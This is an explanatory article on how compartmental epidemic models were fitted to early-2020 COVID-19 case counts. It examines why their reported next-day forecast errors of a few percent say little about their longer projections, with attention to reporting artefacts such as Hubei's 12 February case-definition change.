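# Next-day forecast accuracy of compartmental epidemic models in the early COVID-19 outbreak, and how the models were judged

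## Compartmental models and the counts they were fitted to in early 2020

A compartmental model of an epidemic divides a population into groups, such as people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who no longer do, and uses equations to describe how people move between them. The approach dates from the early twentieth century, and its best-known form comes from Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. During the early outbreak of COVID-19 (January to June 2020), many research groups fitted such models to the case and death counts that health authorities published each day. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Time-dependent SIR model for COVID-19 with Undetectable Infected Persons*, reported errors of less than 3 percent for nearly all their one-day-ahead forecasts of China's confirmed cases. They used the same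 model to estimate when the Chinese epidemic would peak and end, and the total number of cases (about 80,000).

Whether accuracy of the first kind is a reason to believe statements of the second kind depends partly on what these models assume and partly on the peculiarities of the counts. Some of the relevant evidence is from after June 2020 and is cited with its date.

### The SIR model and its extensions

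The letters SIR stand for susceptible, infected and removed. In a population of $n$ people, $S$ can still catch the disease, $I$ have it and can pass it on, and $R$ have either recovered or died. Recoveries and deaths share a group because neither the recovered nor the dead infect anyone else. Three equations give the rate at which each group changes:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{n}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{n} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

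The transmission rate β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The factor $S/n$ scales this down because some of the people an infected person meets will already have been infected. The removal rate γ is the share of infected people who recover or die per day. Everyone who leaves one group enters another, so the total stays at $n$.

In a city of a million people with 1,000 infected, nearly everyone else susceptible, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, about 300 people catch the disease over the next day and 100 recover or die, which leaves about 1,200 infected. As long as nothing else changes, the number infected keeps growing by about 20 percent a day.

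The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population. In the example, an infected person stays infected for 1/γ = 10 days on average and infects 0.3 people per day, so the ratio is 3. The infected group grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, distinguish this number from the effective reproduction number, which changes over time. In the SIR model, the effective number is β/γ multiplied by $S/n$.

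An epidemic can therefore peak either because the disease runs short of susceptible people or because the rates change when people stay at home or doctors isolate patients sooner. A shortage of susceptible people can hardly have mattered in China in February 2020. The country had 46,550 laboratory-confirmed cases on 13 February in a population of 1.43 billion, and even if only one infection in thirty had been counted, about 0.1 percent of the population would have had the disease. A model that used the true population size could produce a peak only if β fell or γ rose. The three equations do not determine when a government will impose or lift a lockdown, so Chen and colleagues let both rates vary from day to day.

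The SEIR model adds a group of exposed people, who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on. In *Compartmental structures used in modeling COVID-19*, a review of 241 articles, Kong, Duan and colleagues (2022) judged this structure more suitable than plain SIR because COVID-19 has a distinct incubation period. The SEIRD model also adds a group for people who have died, which lets modellers compare its output with reported deaths. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* found SIR or one of its variants at the core of about 54 percent of the forecasting models it reviewed.

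### Fitting a model to data

Nobody observes β and γ directly. A modeller tries out values, computes the curve they imply, and keeps the values whose curve lies closest to the reported counts. A common measure of closeness is the sum of squared differences,

$$\sum_{t} \left( y_t - \hat{y}_t(\beta, \gamma) \right)^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the reported count on day $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ the model's value for that day. With the parameters settled, the modeller runs the equations past the last day of data, each day's values giving the next day's. Shams Eddin, El Hajj and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Comparison of Different Compartmental Models for Predicting COVID-19 Progression*, call this step forward substitution.

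*Transmission patterns of COVID-19 in the mainland of China and the efficacy of control strategies* is a typical example. It estimated its parameters from official reports for 10 January to 17 February 2020 and projected 86,763 cumulative confirmed cases by 2 May, with a 95 percent interval of 86,067 to 87,460. That interval is very narrow for a date 75 days ahead. It presumably covers uncertainty about the parameter values, but not the possibility that the model was wrong or that the parameters would change.

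To fit a model, modellers must also decide which published count corresponds to each group. Chen and colleagues used reported cases that had neither recovered nor died as $I$, and recoveries plus deaths as $R$. This works only where authorities record recoveries. American recovery data were incomplete, so Shams Eddin and colleagues, who worked with US counts from 2020 to 2023, assumed that every infected person recovers or dies within 14 days. An assumption like this largely determines the model's removal rate.

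### Cumulative, active and daily new counts

Health authorities published three kinds of case count, and forecasting each is a different task. The cumulative count is all cases reported so far. The active count is the reported cases that have neither recovered nor died. The daily new count is the cases first reported on a given day. The table shows five days of an invented outbreak that had 80 cumulative cases the day before the table starts.

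| Day | Daily new | Cumulative | Recovered or dead so far | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 30 | 130 | 15 | 115 |
| 3 | 40 | 170 | 25 | 145 |
| 4 | 30 | 200 | 45 | 155 |
| 5 | 25 | 225 | 75 | 150 |

The daily new count is today's cumulative count minus yesterday's (on day 3, 170 − 130 = 40). The active count is the cumulative count minus everyone who has recovered or died (170 − 25 = 145). It also equals the previous day's active count plus new cases, minus new recoveries and deaths. On day 5, 25 people became active cases and 30 recovered or died, so the active count fell from 155 to 150. Daily new cases therefore peak on day 3 and active cases on day 4, while the cumulative count keeps rising and can fall only if someone corrects the records.

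In the SIR model, the active count corresponds to $I$, the cumulative count to $I + R$, and the daily new count to the flow from $S$ to $I$ over one day. The correspondence would be exact if every infection were counted as soon as it occurred.

Official figures follow the same arithmetic, except when earlier counts are corrected. The National Health Commission's *Feb 13* (2020), a daily briefing from China's health ministry, listed 59,804 cumulative cases at the end of 12 February, along with 1,367 deaths and 5,911 recoveries. Subtracting the deaths and recoveries leaves 52,526 active cases, the number the Commission gave. The National Health Commission's *Feb 14* (2020) reported 5,090 new cases on 13 February, but the cumulative count rose by only 4,047 because Hubei province had removed 1,043 earlier cases after checking them. The gap was proportionally larger for deaths. The Commission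 reported 121 new deaths but also removed 108 that Hubei had counted twice, so subtracting one day's total from the next would have given 13.

### Why reported counts are not infections

Case counts in early 2020 missed many infected people because they included only those who had been tested or at least diagnosed. An article in *Significance*, a statistics magazine, argued that confirmed counts are a better indicator of the availability of tests than of how common infection is. Testing rules also differed between countries. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 36 percent of its countries excluded people without symptoms from routine testing and another 32 percent tested them only under certain conditions.

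Under-counting does limited harm to a short-range forecast if the share of infections reported stays constant. If authorities find a steady tenth of all infections, the reported curve is a tenth of the true height but has the correct growth rate. A change in the share distorts that growth rate. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* used its own model to estimate that authorities in mainland China detected and reported about 3.5 percent of cases before 19 January 2020 (95 percent interval 1.7 to 8.3) and 36.6 percent afterwards (26.1 to 55.4). Both estimates are rough, but an increase of around tenfold would make reported cases rise sharply even if the number of infections did not change. In a model fitted across that date with a constant reporting share, this rise would appear as increased transmission.

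Delays in diagnosis cause a similar problem. In Wuhan, the capital of Hubei, the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis fell from 20 days in the first phase of the epidemic to 3 days in the last, according to *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*. Early on, a day's new cases were mostly people infected at least three weeks before. As the delay shrank, the daily counts combined older and more recent infections.

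Daily counts also varied with the working week. Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, found a 7.0-day cycle in both cases and deaths in US data up to 28 June 2020. In New York City, the number of tests dipped on Sundays and peaked on Wednesdays and Thursdays, and once they had removed the longer trend, positive tests closely followed total tests (a correlation of 0.96). When they dated deaths in New York and Los Angeles by the day they occurred, they found no clear weekly cycle. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series data*, found weekend under-reporting across 200 countries in figures up to March 2023. In UK deaths, the weekly cycle was strong by date of report and undetectable by date of death, though the United Kingdom was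 the only country for which they could make that comparison. A forecast of the next day's new cases is therefore to some extent a forecast of how much testing and reporting will happen that day.

### Hubei's change of case definition on 12 February 2020

The most abrupt break in the early Chinese data occurred because Hubei changed what it counted as a confirmed case. A confirmed case had required a positive laboratory test, but on 12 February Hubei began to include clinically diagnosed cases, meaning suspected patients whose chest images showed pneumonia. The Commission explained that this would allow these patients to receive standard treatment sooner. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19 Case Counts* reports that the rule was part of diagnostic criteria released on 4 February.

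Daily new cases fell from 3,887 on 4 February to 2,015 on 11 February (National Health Commission, 2020). For 12 February, the Commission reported 15,152 new cases. Hubei had 14,840 of them, including 13,332 that were clinically diagnosed. The cumulative count had been 44,653 on 11 February, and the active count 38,800 (National Health Commission, *Feb 12*, 2020). In one day, the cumulative count rose by 34 percent and the active count by 35 percent.

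Without the clinically diagnosed cases, the day's figure would have been 1,820, continuing the decline. The World Health Organization (WHO) published that figure in its *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February. WHO counted only laboratory-confirmed cases, for consistency, and mentioned that it had asked China when in the outbreak the clinically diagnosed cases had occurred. The day therefore had two official figures, one more than seven times the previous day's and one below it. In its table for 14 February, WHO (2020) split Hubei's cumulative total into 36,602 laboratory-confirmed and 15,384 clinically diagnosed cases.

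Modellers handled the break in different ways. Chen and colleagues called 12 February unpredictable and exempted it from their claim of errors below 3 percent. This seems fair when judging the model, since no equation for the spread of a virus can anticipate an administrative decision, but it leaves out a very large error that anyone relying on the forecasts would have faced. *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* reports that many other groups ended their data before 13 February. That paper instead set a parameter by hand for that one day so that its curve would reproduce the surge.

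### Fits, forecasts and projections

That adjustment illustrates the difference between a fit and a forecast. The curve matches the surge because the modellers already knew about it. A fit is the agreement between a model and the data used to choose its parameters, and a model with enough adjustable parameters can follow almost any series closely, whether or not it captures how the disease spreads. An out-of-sample forecast is scored on data that played no part in fitting or tuning. For the Chinese model fitted to reports up to 17 February, agreement up to that date is a fit, and the test begins on 18 February. Modellers can tune on test data without meaning to. A modeller who tries several versions on past data and publishes the one with the smallest next-day errors has used those days for tuning, even if each forecast drew only on earlier counts.

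A forecast's horizon is the time between the last data used to make it and the date it is for. A next-day forecast has a horizon of one day.

Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, describe forecasts as unconditional predictions of what will happen, and scenario projections as predictions of what would happen if certain conditions held. They acknowledge that forecasts also rest on assumptions, but a forecaster should include any doubt about those assumptions in the stated uncertainty, whereas someone making a projection states the assumptions and usually attaches no probability to them. Usage varies. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, British government modellers use "projection" only for an extrapolation with constant parameters, and "scenario" when the parameters change. Here, "projection" means any statement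 of what would happen under stated assumptions, such as a continued lockdown.

Observers can compare a forecast with what happened, but *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* points out that a projection is much harder to assess fairly this way. If the condition a projection assumes is not met, a mismatch with the outcome does not refute it. In March 2020, for example, Imperial College London projected that millions would die without social distancing. Governments acted, and the epidemic then departed from the worst-case scenarios, as *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes.

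Early COVID-19 papers often included both forecasts and conditional projections. Chen and colleagues forecast the next day's cases, a figure that could be checked against the next briefing. They also projected that the epidemic in China would end about six weeks after its peak if the control policies of the time stayed in place.

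## How a fitted model forecasts the next day

Chen and colleagues calculate two rates from each day's counts, extrapolate each rate by one day, and apply the results to the latest active count. The method is simple enough to show how accurately a forecaster must predict the rates to get a small next-day error. The next-day forecasts cover only reported cases. The "undetectable infected persons" in the paper's title are part of an extension of the model for asymptomatic infections.

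### From daily counts to daily rates

Chen and colleagues replaced the continuous SIR equations with a version that moves in steps of one day, and gave β and γ a new value at each step. They also assumed that nearly everyone was still susceptible, so $S/n$ is about 1 and drops out. Two equations remain:

$$I(t+1) = \left(1 + \beta(t) - \gamma(t)\right) I(t), \qquad R(t+1) = R(t) + \gamma(t)\, I(t)$$

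Here $I(t)$ is the active count on day $t$ (the paper's own symbol is $X$), and $R(t)$ is the number of people who have recovered or died so far. Since health authorities published both counts, the equations can be solved for the rates:

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{R(t+1) - R(t)}{I(t)}, \qquad \beta(t) = \frac{I(t+1)}{I(t)} - 1 + \gamma(t)$$

γ is the next day's recoveries and deaths divided by today's active count, and β is the next day's new cases divided by the same count. The table applies these formulas to the invented outbreak with active counts of 90, 115, 145, 155 and 150.

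| Day | Active | New cases next day | Recoveries and deaths next day | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 115 | 40 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 145 | 30 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 155 | 25 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Leaving out $S/n$ did no harm in China, where only a tiny share of the population had been infected. Pimentel and Alves (2025), in *Modification of a Numerical Method Using FIR Filters*, reprogrammed the method for a Brazilian state and kept $S/n$, which matters more where more of the population has been infected.

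The modeller calculates two rates from each day's two new numbers, so the rates reproduce any series of past counts exactly, unless the active count is zero. The same equations would fit the number of guests in a hotel, with arrivals and departures as fractions of the guests already there. A close match to past counts is therefore no evidence that the SIR model describes how COVID-19 spreads. The method can fail only in predicting the next rates.

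### Predicting the next rates

A day's rates depend on the following day's counts. Suppose the latest counts are from day $T-1$ and the forecast is for day $T$. The most recent rates that anyone can calculate are those for day $T-2$, and the forecast needs those for day $T-1$. Chen and colleagues predicted each rate from its last three values:

$$\hat\beta(T-1) = a_0 + a_1\beta(T-2) + a_2\beta(T-3) + a_3\beta(T-4)$$

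A second equation, with its own coefficients $b_0$ to $b_3$, does the same for γ. Engineers call this kind of weighted sum a finite impulse response filter and use it to track a signal in noisy data.

The coefficients come from past data. Each past day on which the rate and its three predecessors are all available is one training example. Ordinary least squares would pick the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared misses over these examples. This can go wrong when examples are few and the inputs resemble one another, as the rates of consecutive days usually do. The procedure may then choose a large positive weight for one day and a large negative weight for the next because the combination happens to match the noise. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. For β, it minimises

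$$\sum_{t} \left(\beta(t) - \hat\beta(t)\right)^2 + \alpha_1 \sum_{j=0}^{3} a_j^2$$

A larger $\alpha_1$ shrinks the weights on recent days and keeps the prediction closer to the average of past rates. When $\alpha_1 = 0$, the method is ordinary least squares.

Chen and colleagues set this penalty to 0.03 for β and to 0.000001 for γ. Consider a simplified model with a constant and only one past rate, and suppose that this rate differed from its average by 0.03 on each of ten days, so that the squared differences add up to 0.009. Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight by roughly 0.009/(0.009 + α), where α is the penalty. This factor is 0.23 for β and 0.9999 for γ, so the prediction of β would respond only weakly to the latest value, while the penalty would barely affect the prediction of γ. China's β varied more than this, so the penalty probably weakened its response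 less than in this example.

With both rates predicted, the forecast is one multiplication:

$$\hat I(T) = \left(1 + \hat\beta(T-1) - \hat\gamma(T-1)\right) I(T-1)$$

The forecast of the removed count is $\hat R(T) = R(T-1) + \hat\gamma(T-1)\, I(T-1)$.

In the invented outbreak, a forecaster on day 5 knows of 150 active cases and has rates for days 2, 3 and 4. Weighting the three days equally gives β = 0.24 and γ = 0.14, and a forecast of 165 active cases for day 6. Putting all the weight on day 4 gives β = 0.16 and γ = 0.19, and a forecast of 145. The choice of weights matters here because the rates are large and changing fast.

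To forecast further ahead, the program repeats the calculation, using its predicted rates and counts as if they were data. Chen and colleagues obtained their turning point and final total for China this way.

### The results for China

Chen and colleagues tested the method on national counts up to 2 March 2020 and trained it on data from 27 January onwards. Their errors were within 3 percent for both the active and removed counts, except for the removed count on 1, 3 and 5 February. They excluded the days affected by Hubei's change of case definition on 12 February. They also used the 2 March counts to forecast the next day.

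The three exceptions probably occurred because so few people had recovered by then. An error in the predicted γ shifts the forecasts of both counts by the same number of people, but that number is a larger percentage of the smaller count. On 11 February, the official figures implied 38,800 active cases and 5,853 recoveries and deaths. An error of 0.005 in the predicted γ would put each forecast off by 194 people, or 0.5 percent of the active count and 3.3 percent of the removed count. At the start of the month, the removed count was even smaller relative to the active count.

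Forecast errors would have been much larger on the days that Chen and colleagues excluded. The cumulative count rose by 15,151 on 12 February, which gives a β of 0.39 for 11 February. Counting only the 1,820 new cases that were not clinically diagnosed gives 0.047. Even a forecaster who knew this second value and the exact number of recoveries and deaths in advance would have forecast about 39,200 active cases, 25 percent below the reported 52,526.

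Setting aside 12 February alone would not have removed the effect of the change. Each prediction uses three past rates, so the value of 0.39 is an input to the forecasts for 13, 14 and 15 February unless the modeller removes it. If each past day had a weight of one third, the value would raise the predicted β by about 0.11, and the forecast active count by about 11 percent of the previous day's count. The value also stays in the training data for every later forecast.

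### Why the next-day error is small

The size of a miss follows directly from the equations. The reported count for day $T$ equals $(1 + \beta - \gamma)$ times the count for day $T-1$, by the definition of the two rates. The forecast has the same form with predicted rates. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat I(T) - I(T) = \left[(\hat\beta - \beta) - (\hat\gamma - \gamma)\right] I(T-1)$$

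where all the rates are those for day $T-1$. The miss is the error in the predicted difference between β and γ, multiplied by yesterday's active count. The forecaster already has yesterday's count from the official briefing and has to predict only the change. When the daily change is a few percent of the count, even a poor prediction of it produces a small percentage error.

For 1 March, the last day whose rates they could calculate, Chen and colleagues gave a transmission rate β of 0.00383 and a removal rate γ of 0.08493. For every 10,000 active cases that day, there were about 38 new cases by the next day and 849 recoveries or deaths, which left 9,189 active cases. A forecast using twice the true β would have been 9,227, about 0.4 percent too high, and a forecast assuming no transmission would have been too low by the same amount.

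If the predicted γ had been exact, the predicted β could have been eight times too high and the error would still have been below 3 percent. Errors in the two rates can also cancel. If both predictions are too high by 0.05, the forecast of the active count is exactly right, although the mistake would show up in the forecast of the removed count.

An error in γ had more effect at this stage. Doubling γ would have lowered the forecast to about 8,340, which is 9 percent too low. By early March, forecasting the active count depended mostly on predicting how many patients would recover, so a small forecast error is very weak evidence that the method modeled transmission correctly.

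The transmission rate β matters much more for the number of cases still to come than for the next day's count. If both rates stayed at their values for 1 March, every 10,000 active cases would lead to about 470 further cases before the epidemic died out. Overestimating β by a factor of two would raise that projection to about 990, but would change the next day's active count by only 0.4 percent.

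Forecasting active cases to within 3 percent was harder when the epidemic was growing quickly. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, for example, 10,000 active cases become 12,000 in a day. A forecast within 3 percent of that figure can be off by at most 360 cases, or 18 percent of the 2,000-case increase. Errors below 3 percent during fast growth are therefore better evidence that the predicted rates were accurate than equally small errors in early March.

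Each forecast in the test also started from a newly reported count. If Monday's forecast was too low, Tuesday's started from Monday's official figure, so the error did not carry over. Some later accounts omit this detail. *Predictive Models for Forecasting Public Health Scenarios*, a 2022 review, describes the model as "apparently able to predict the evolution of the pandemic in China" with errors of less than 3 percent. That wording suggests a forecast of the epidemic's whole course, but the 3 percent refers to separate one-day forecasts.

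### Whether the forecasts used only earlier data

The algorithm, as Pimentel and Alves describe it, takes the counts up to day $T-1$ and first outputs a forecast for day $T$. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they reran it for each day of the test, estimating new coefficients every time. If they did, each forecast used only earlier counts. They could instead have estimated the coefficients once, from all the data up to 2 March, and applied them to the whole period. A "forecast" for 5 February would then have used the right starting count but coefficients that partly reflected what happened later in the month.

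They also do not explain how they chose the penalties of 0.03 and 0.000001. The two values differ by a factor of 30,000, so they are unlikely to be a software default. If the group picked the values that gave the smallest errors on the test days, the reported errors somewhat understate the errors to expect on new data.

The publication dates do not show whether Chen and colleagues made their forecasts before the outcomes were known. They first posted the paper on 28 February, so nobody outside the group could have seen most of the scored forecasts before the outcomes. In the final preprint version, dated 28 April, the test still ends on 2 March, although eight more weeks of Chinese data existed by then. Chen and colleagues repeated the claim about next-day errors in the abstract of the article they published in *IEEE Transactions on Network Science and Engineering* in October 2020.

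The errors would probably have been small under either procedure, because most of the accuracy comes from yesterday's count. The missing information matters more to readers who take the 3 percent as evidence that the method captured how the rates change over time, which is necessary for projecting the peak.

### How much data the method needs

Liao, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *TW-SIR*, acknowledged that the model's prediction error was very small but objected that training it requires enough data, so it is unsuitable for the early stage of an epidemic. They made this point in passing while introducing their own rival model.

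The number of training examples partly supports them. A forecast for 1 February that used only the five counts from 27 to 31 January would have had four daily rates. These make one training example, the rate for 30 January with the three rates before it, for fitting four coefficients. The forecast for 12 February would have had 12 examples, and the one for 3 March would have had 32.

Ridge regression still gives an answer with one example. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the example perfectly, but the ridge penalty favours the smallest ones. If all four rates had been 0.3, the predicted rate would have been 0.293. With so little data, the method roughly repeats the latest rate, which may be adequate for a next-day forecast. Having only one example is a much stronger objection to longer projections, since it cannot show how quickly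 a lockdown will reduce transmission.

Pimentel and Alves left out the counts from March and April 2020 in the state of Minas Gerais because they were too small to show a clear trend. They then ran the method on 45 days of counts starting on the first day of each month from May to November, and each time forecast the following seven days. They measured error as the largest daily miss of the week divided by the week's largest reported count. The table gives the results for infected people, first with Chen and colleagues' settings and then with a modified method that predicts each rate from its last 11 values and re-estimates the coefficients after each forecast day.

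| Week forecast, 2020 | Error with original method (%) | Error with modified method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15–21 June | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 16–22 July | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| 15–21 August | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| 15–21 September | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| 16–22 October | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 15–21 November | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 16–22 December | 1.9 | 0.6 |

These errors are over a week, so they do not contradict the Chinese next-day results. But they show that 45 days of counts do not guarantee an accurate forecast, because the original method had that much data in every case and its error still ranged from 0.5 to 17 percent.

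The comparison has two weaknesses. Pimentel and Alves used the accumulated number of infected people in place of the model's active count. An accumulated total tends to grow by a smaller percentage each week as it gets larger, which probably explains some of the improvement after July. They also tried 36 combinations of penalties, with two numbers of past days, and selected the settings that did well in most of the months they then reported. The modified method's lower errors are therefore partly due to tuning on the test data. The original settings came from another country's epidemic, so the Brazilian weeks were an out-of-sample test of those settings.

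## Next-day error levels reported for other compartmental models

Next-day errors of a few percent were common among compartmental models in 2020. Besides Chen and colleagues, other groups reported such errors for US states, Italy and Chinese provinces. Their models differed in structure, but all forecast cumulative or active counts, and the groups published their results after the outcomes were known.

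### US states and Italy

In *Adaptive Susceptible-Infectious-Removed Model for Continuous Estimation of the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Shapiro, Karim and colleagues (2021) used cumulative confirmed cases in every US state from 29 February to 2 September 2020. They treated these cases as the removed group, because Americans who tested positive were expected to isolate or go to hospital and would no longer mix freely. The infected group is therefore people who are spreading the virus but have not yet tested positive. Nobody can count them, so the model has to infer their number.

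The group set the removal rate γ at 1/6 per day, assuming that people spread the virus for six days before they isolate. They then fitted only β to seven days of counts, forecast the cumulative count one, three and seven days ahead, moved the window forward a day and repeated the process. Each forecast used only earlier counts, although the group could have chosen the window length with hindsight.

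The average next-day error ranged from 0.8 percent in Vermont and the District of Columbia to 2.6 percent in Kentucky. Shapiro and colleagues call their measure the "mean absolute prediction error" and give it in percent, so it is presumably the MAPE. At seven days, the error ranged from 4.4 percent in the District of Columbia to 16.2 percent in New York. States with small next-day errors did not always have small errors at seven days. New York's error was slightly lower than California's on the next day (1.5 against 1.7 percent) but much higher at seven days (16.2 against 6.3 percent).

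The seven-day forecasts were far too high when the reproduction number was falling quickly, probably because the model carried forward a β fitted to the past week, which is too high when people have just begun to stay at home. The next-day forecast has the same error, but it builds up for only one day.

Shapiro and colleagues also simulated a sudden 50 percent increase in testing from 12 April 2020, with no change in the epidemic itself. The next-day forecasts adapted within a week. The estimated reproduction number jumped even though transmission had not increased, and it took up to two weeks to return to its earlier course. For some of that time, the model probably forecast reported cases well while its estimate of transmission was wrong.

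Liao and colleagues forecast active cases with a time-window SIR model that estimates β and γ every day from the last few days of counts. The model then predicts the ratio β/γ and the difference β − γ, each from its value the day before, and converts them back into β and γ. The group considered the ratio and the difference easier to predict than the rates themselves, which fluctuate a lot.

Only the difference between the two rates has much effect on the next day's active count. Equal errors in the rates cancel out, as they do in the method of Chen and colleagues, so a small next-day error does not show that either rate was right.

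The abstract of Liao and colleagues' article mentions data from seven countries between February and July 2020 and a single-day error within 5 percent, but the article presents next-day errors only for Italy. They plotted predictions of Italy's reproduction number and growth rate for 1 June to 2 July, when growth was close to zero. If the error figures cover the same weeks, staying within 5 percent was fairly easy. It would have been much harder early in the outbreak, because their highest estimate of Italy's growth rate β − γ was 0.98 per day. Growth in their model is exponential, so at that rate active cases would multiply by about 2.7 in a day.

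They also tuned the model on the test data. For each country they tried windows of 3 to 30 days and kept the length with the smallest average error, calculated as the mean of

$$\frac{|\hat I(t) - I(t)|}{I(t)}$$

over the days of the series. The best window was four days for Italy and seven for China. With only one setting to choose and months of data, this probably improved the reported errors only a little.

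### Chinese provinces in February 2020

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting and analyzing the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, tested an SEIRD model on 34 regions, including Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and separately on Wuhan. They adjusted the parameters daily to the latest data and forecast the next day's cumulative cases. They calculated the error as the forecast minus the reported count, divided by the reported count, so a negative error means the forecast was too low.

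For 14 February, the forecasts for 29 of the 34 regions were within 3 percent. The largest error was 5.1 percent, in Liaoning, where the model forecast 123 cases and the authorities reported 117. For 25 February, the forecasts for 20 regions were exactly right and another four were within 0.1 percent. The national error shrank from −1.0 percent to −0.03 percent.

Most of this improvement came from the slowdown of the epidemic. The national forecast for 14 February was 619 cases too low. Liu and colleagues dated counts by the day of publication, so this forecast was for the total at the end of 13 February. The National Health Commission's cumulative count rose by 4,047 that day, so the error was about 15 percent of the daily increase. The forecast for 25 February was 22 cases too low. Chen and colleagues give a cumulative count of 80,151 for 2 March, which implies roughly 400 new cases a day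 in mainland China over the week in between. If the increase on the day being forecast was similar, the error was about 5 percent of it.

The error became 34 times smaller relative to the cumulative count, but only about three times smaller relative to the day's increase. Even the smaller improvement is based on just two days and may be partly due to luck. On 14 February, the forecasts were 807 cases too low for Hubei and a total of 188 too high for the other regions, so the errors partly cancelled out in the national figure.

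The slowdown is also visible in individual provinces. In 18 of the 34 regions, the cumulative count grew by less than 7 percent over the eleven days, or about 0.6 percent a day. Gansu went from 90 cases to 91, and Qinghai stayed at 18. The largest errors on 25 February were in Taiwan (−6.7 percent) and Hong Kong (−7.4 percent), the two places where cases had grown fastest since 14 February. Cases had also grown by 44 percent in Shandong, but the forecast there was off by only two cases.

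Forecasts of recoveries were much less accurate, with errors for 25 February of −6.03 percent in Wuhan, −3.12 percent in Hubei and −2.46 percent nationally. The national error was about 80 times larger than the error for confirmed cases from the same model, refitted to the same day's data. Recoveries were still rising quickly, with more than a thousand patients leaving hospital every day from mid-February to mid-March. The model forecast 2,599 total deaths in Hubei, 1.4 percent more than the actual 2,563.

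The model also assumes that β shrinks by a constant fraction each day. Liu and colleagues found that changing this fraction had little effect on case numbers at first but a dramatic effect later. A next-day test could therefore hardly show whether they had chosen the right value, even though their projection of about 83,000 cases by the end of the epidemic depended on it.

### The reported errors side by side

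| Study | Place and period (2020) | Refitting | Series forecast | Next-day error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | China, to 2 March | Not stated | Active count; recoveries plus deaths | Within 3% each day, except recoveries plus deaths on three days; days around 12 February excluded |
| Shapiro and colleagues | US states, 29 February to 2 September | Daily, on the last 7 days | Cumulative cases | State averages of 0.8% to 2.6% |
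| Liao and colleagues | Italy, data to 2 July | Daily, on the last 4 days | Active count | Within 5% each day |
| Liu and colleagues | 34 Chinese regions, 14 February | Daily | Cumulative cases | 0% to 5.1% in size; China −1.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 34 Chinese regions, 25 February | Daily | Cumulative cases | 0% to 7.4% in size; China −0.03% |
| Liu and colleagues | China, 25 February | Daily | Recoveries | Wuhan −6.03%; Hubei −3.12%; China −2.46% |

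These figures do not show which model was best. An average error of 2.6 percent over six months can include days with much larger errors, whereas "within 5 percent" limits the error on every day. The counts also grew at different speeds, and a slowly growing count is easier to forecast with any model.

The models may not have needed compartments to achieve such errors. Liu and colleagues also trained a neural network that had no equations for infection or recovery. Its inputs were the previous day's cumulative count and an estimate of how many infected people had arrived from Wuhan. On the 12 forecasts they report for both models, the average absolute error was 1.5 percent for the network and 1.6 percent for the SEIRD model.

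### Daily new counts

None of the studies in the table reports a percentage error for next-day forecasts of new cases. Tests over longer horizons suggest that such errors would have been larger. *Mathematical and Computer Modeling of COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics in Bulgaria* (2020) used an SEIR model to forecast two weeks of active cases, recoveries and daily cases, and found daily cases the hardest to predict because the numbers were small and fluctuated. *Tracking the early depleting transmission dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) found that a modified SIR model for Malaysia had its lowest MAPE for cumulative cases, followed by active cases, daily new cases and the removed group.

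*Forecasting daily COVID-19 cases with gradient boosted regression trees and other methods* compared several methods, including the SIR model, on daily cases in 25 US metropolitan areas from 15 November to 12 December 2020, at horizons of 7 and 28 days. The SIR model performed so poorly that the study left it out of its further tests on early 2021. The study covered a later phase of the pandemic than the early outbreak, and the model may still do well at a one-day horizon.

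*Predicting the incidence of COVID-19 using data mining*, which did not use a compartmental model, forecast new cases worldwide for 30 March to 12 April 2020. The daily errors ranged from 0.6 to 18.7 percent and averaged 8.3 percent. Some forecasts were too high and others too low, so the error for the two-week total was only 1.55 percent. Combining regions also reduced the error. The smallest error for any continent was about 18 percent, in South America, and the errors for Africa and Australia exceeded 80 percent.

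### Real-time and retrospective tests

A real-time forecaster has to make each prediction before the outcome is known, using the data available that day. The four studies in the table do not show that the researchers did this. Shapiro and colleagues submitted their article on 17 September 2020, two weeks after the end of their data. Liu and colleagues say they adjusted their model daily in February, but they published the results in August.

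Retrospective tests can be valid if each forecast uses only earlier data, but modellers still have advantages that a real-time forecaster lacks. Authorities may have corrected the counts in the meantime, and modellers can fix problems they know about. When plotting their model against the data, Liu and colleagues scaled up the counts for Hubei and Wuhan from before 12 February to match the new case definition. This makes sense for studying the course of the epidemic, but nobody could have done it in early February.

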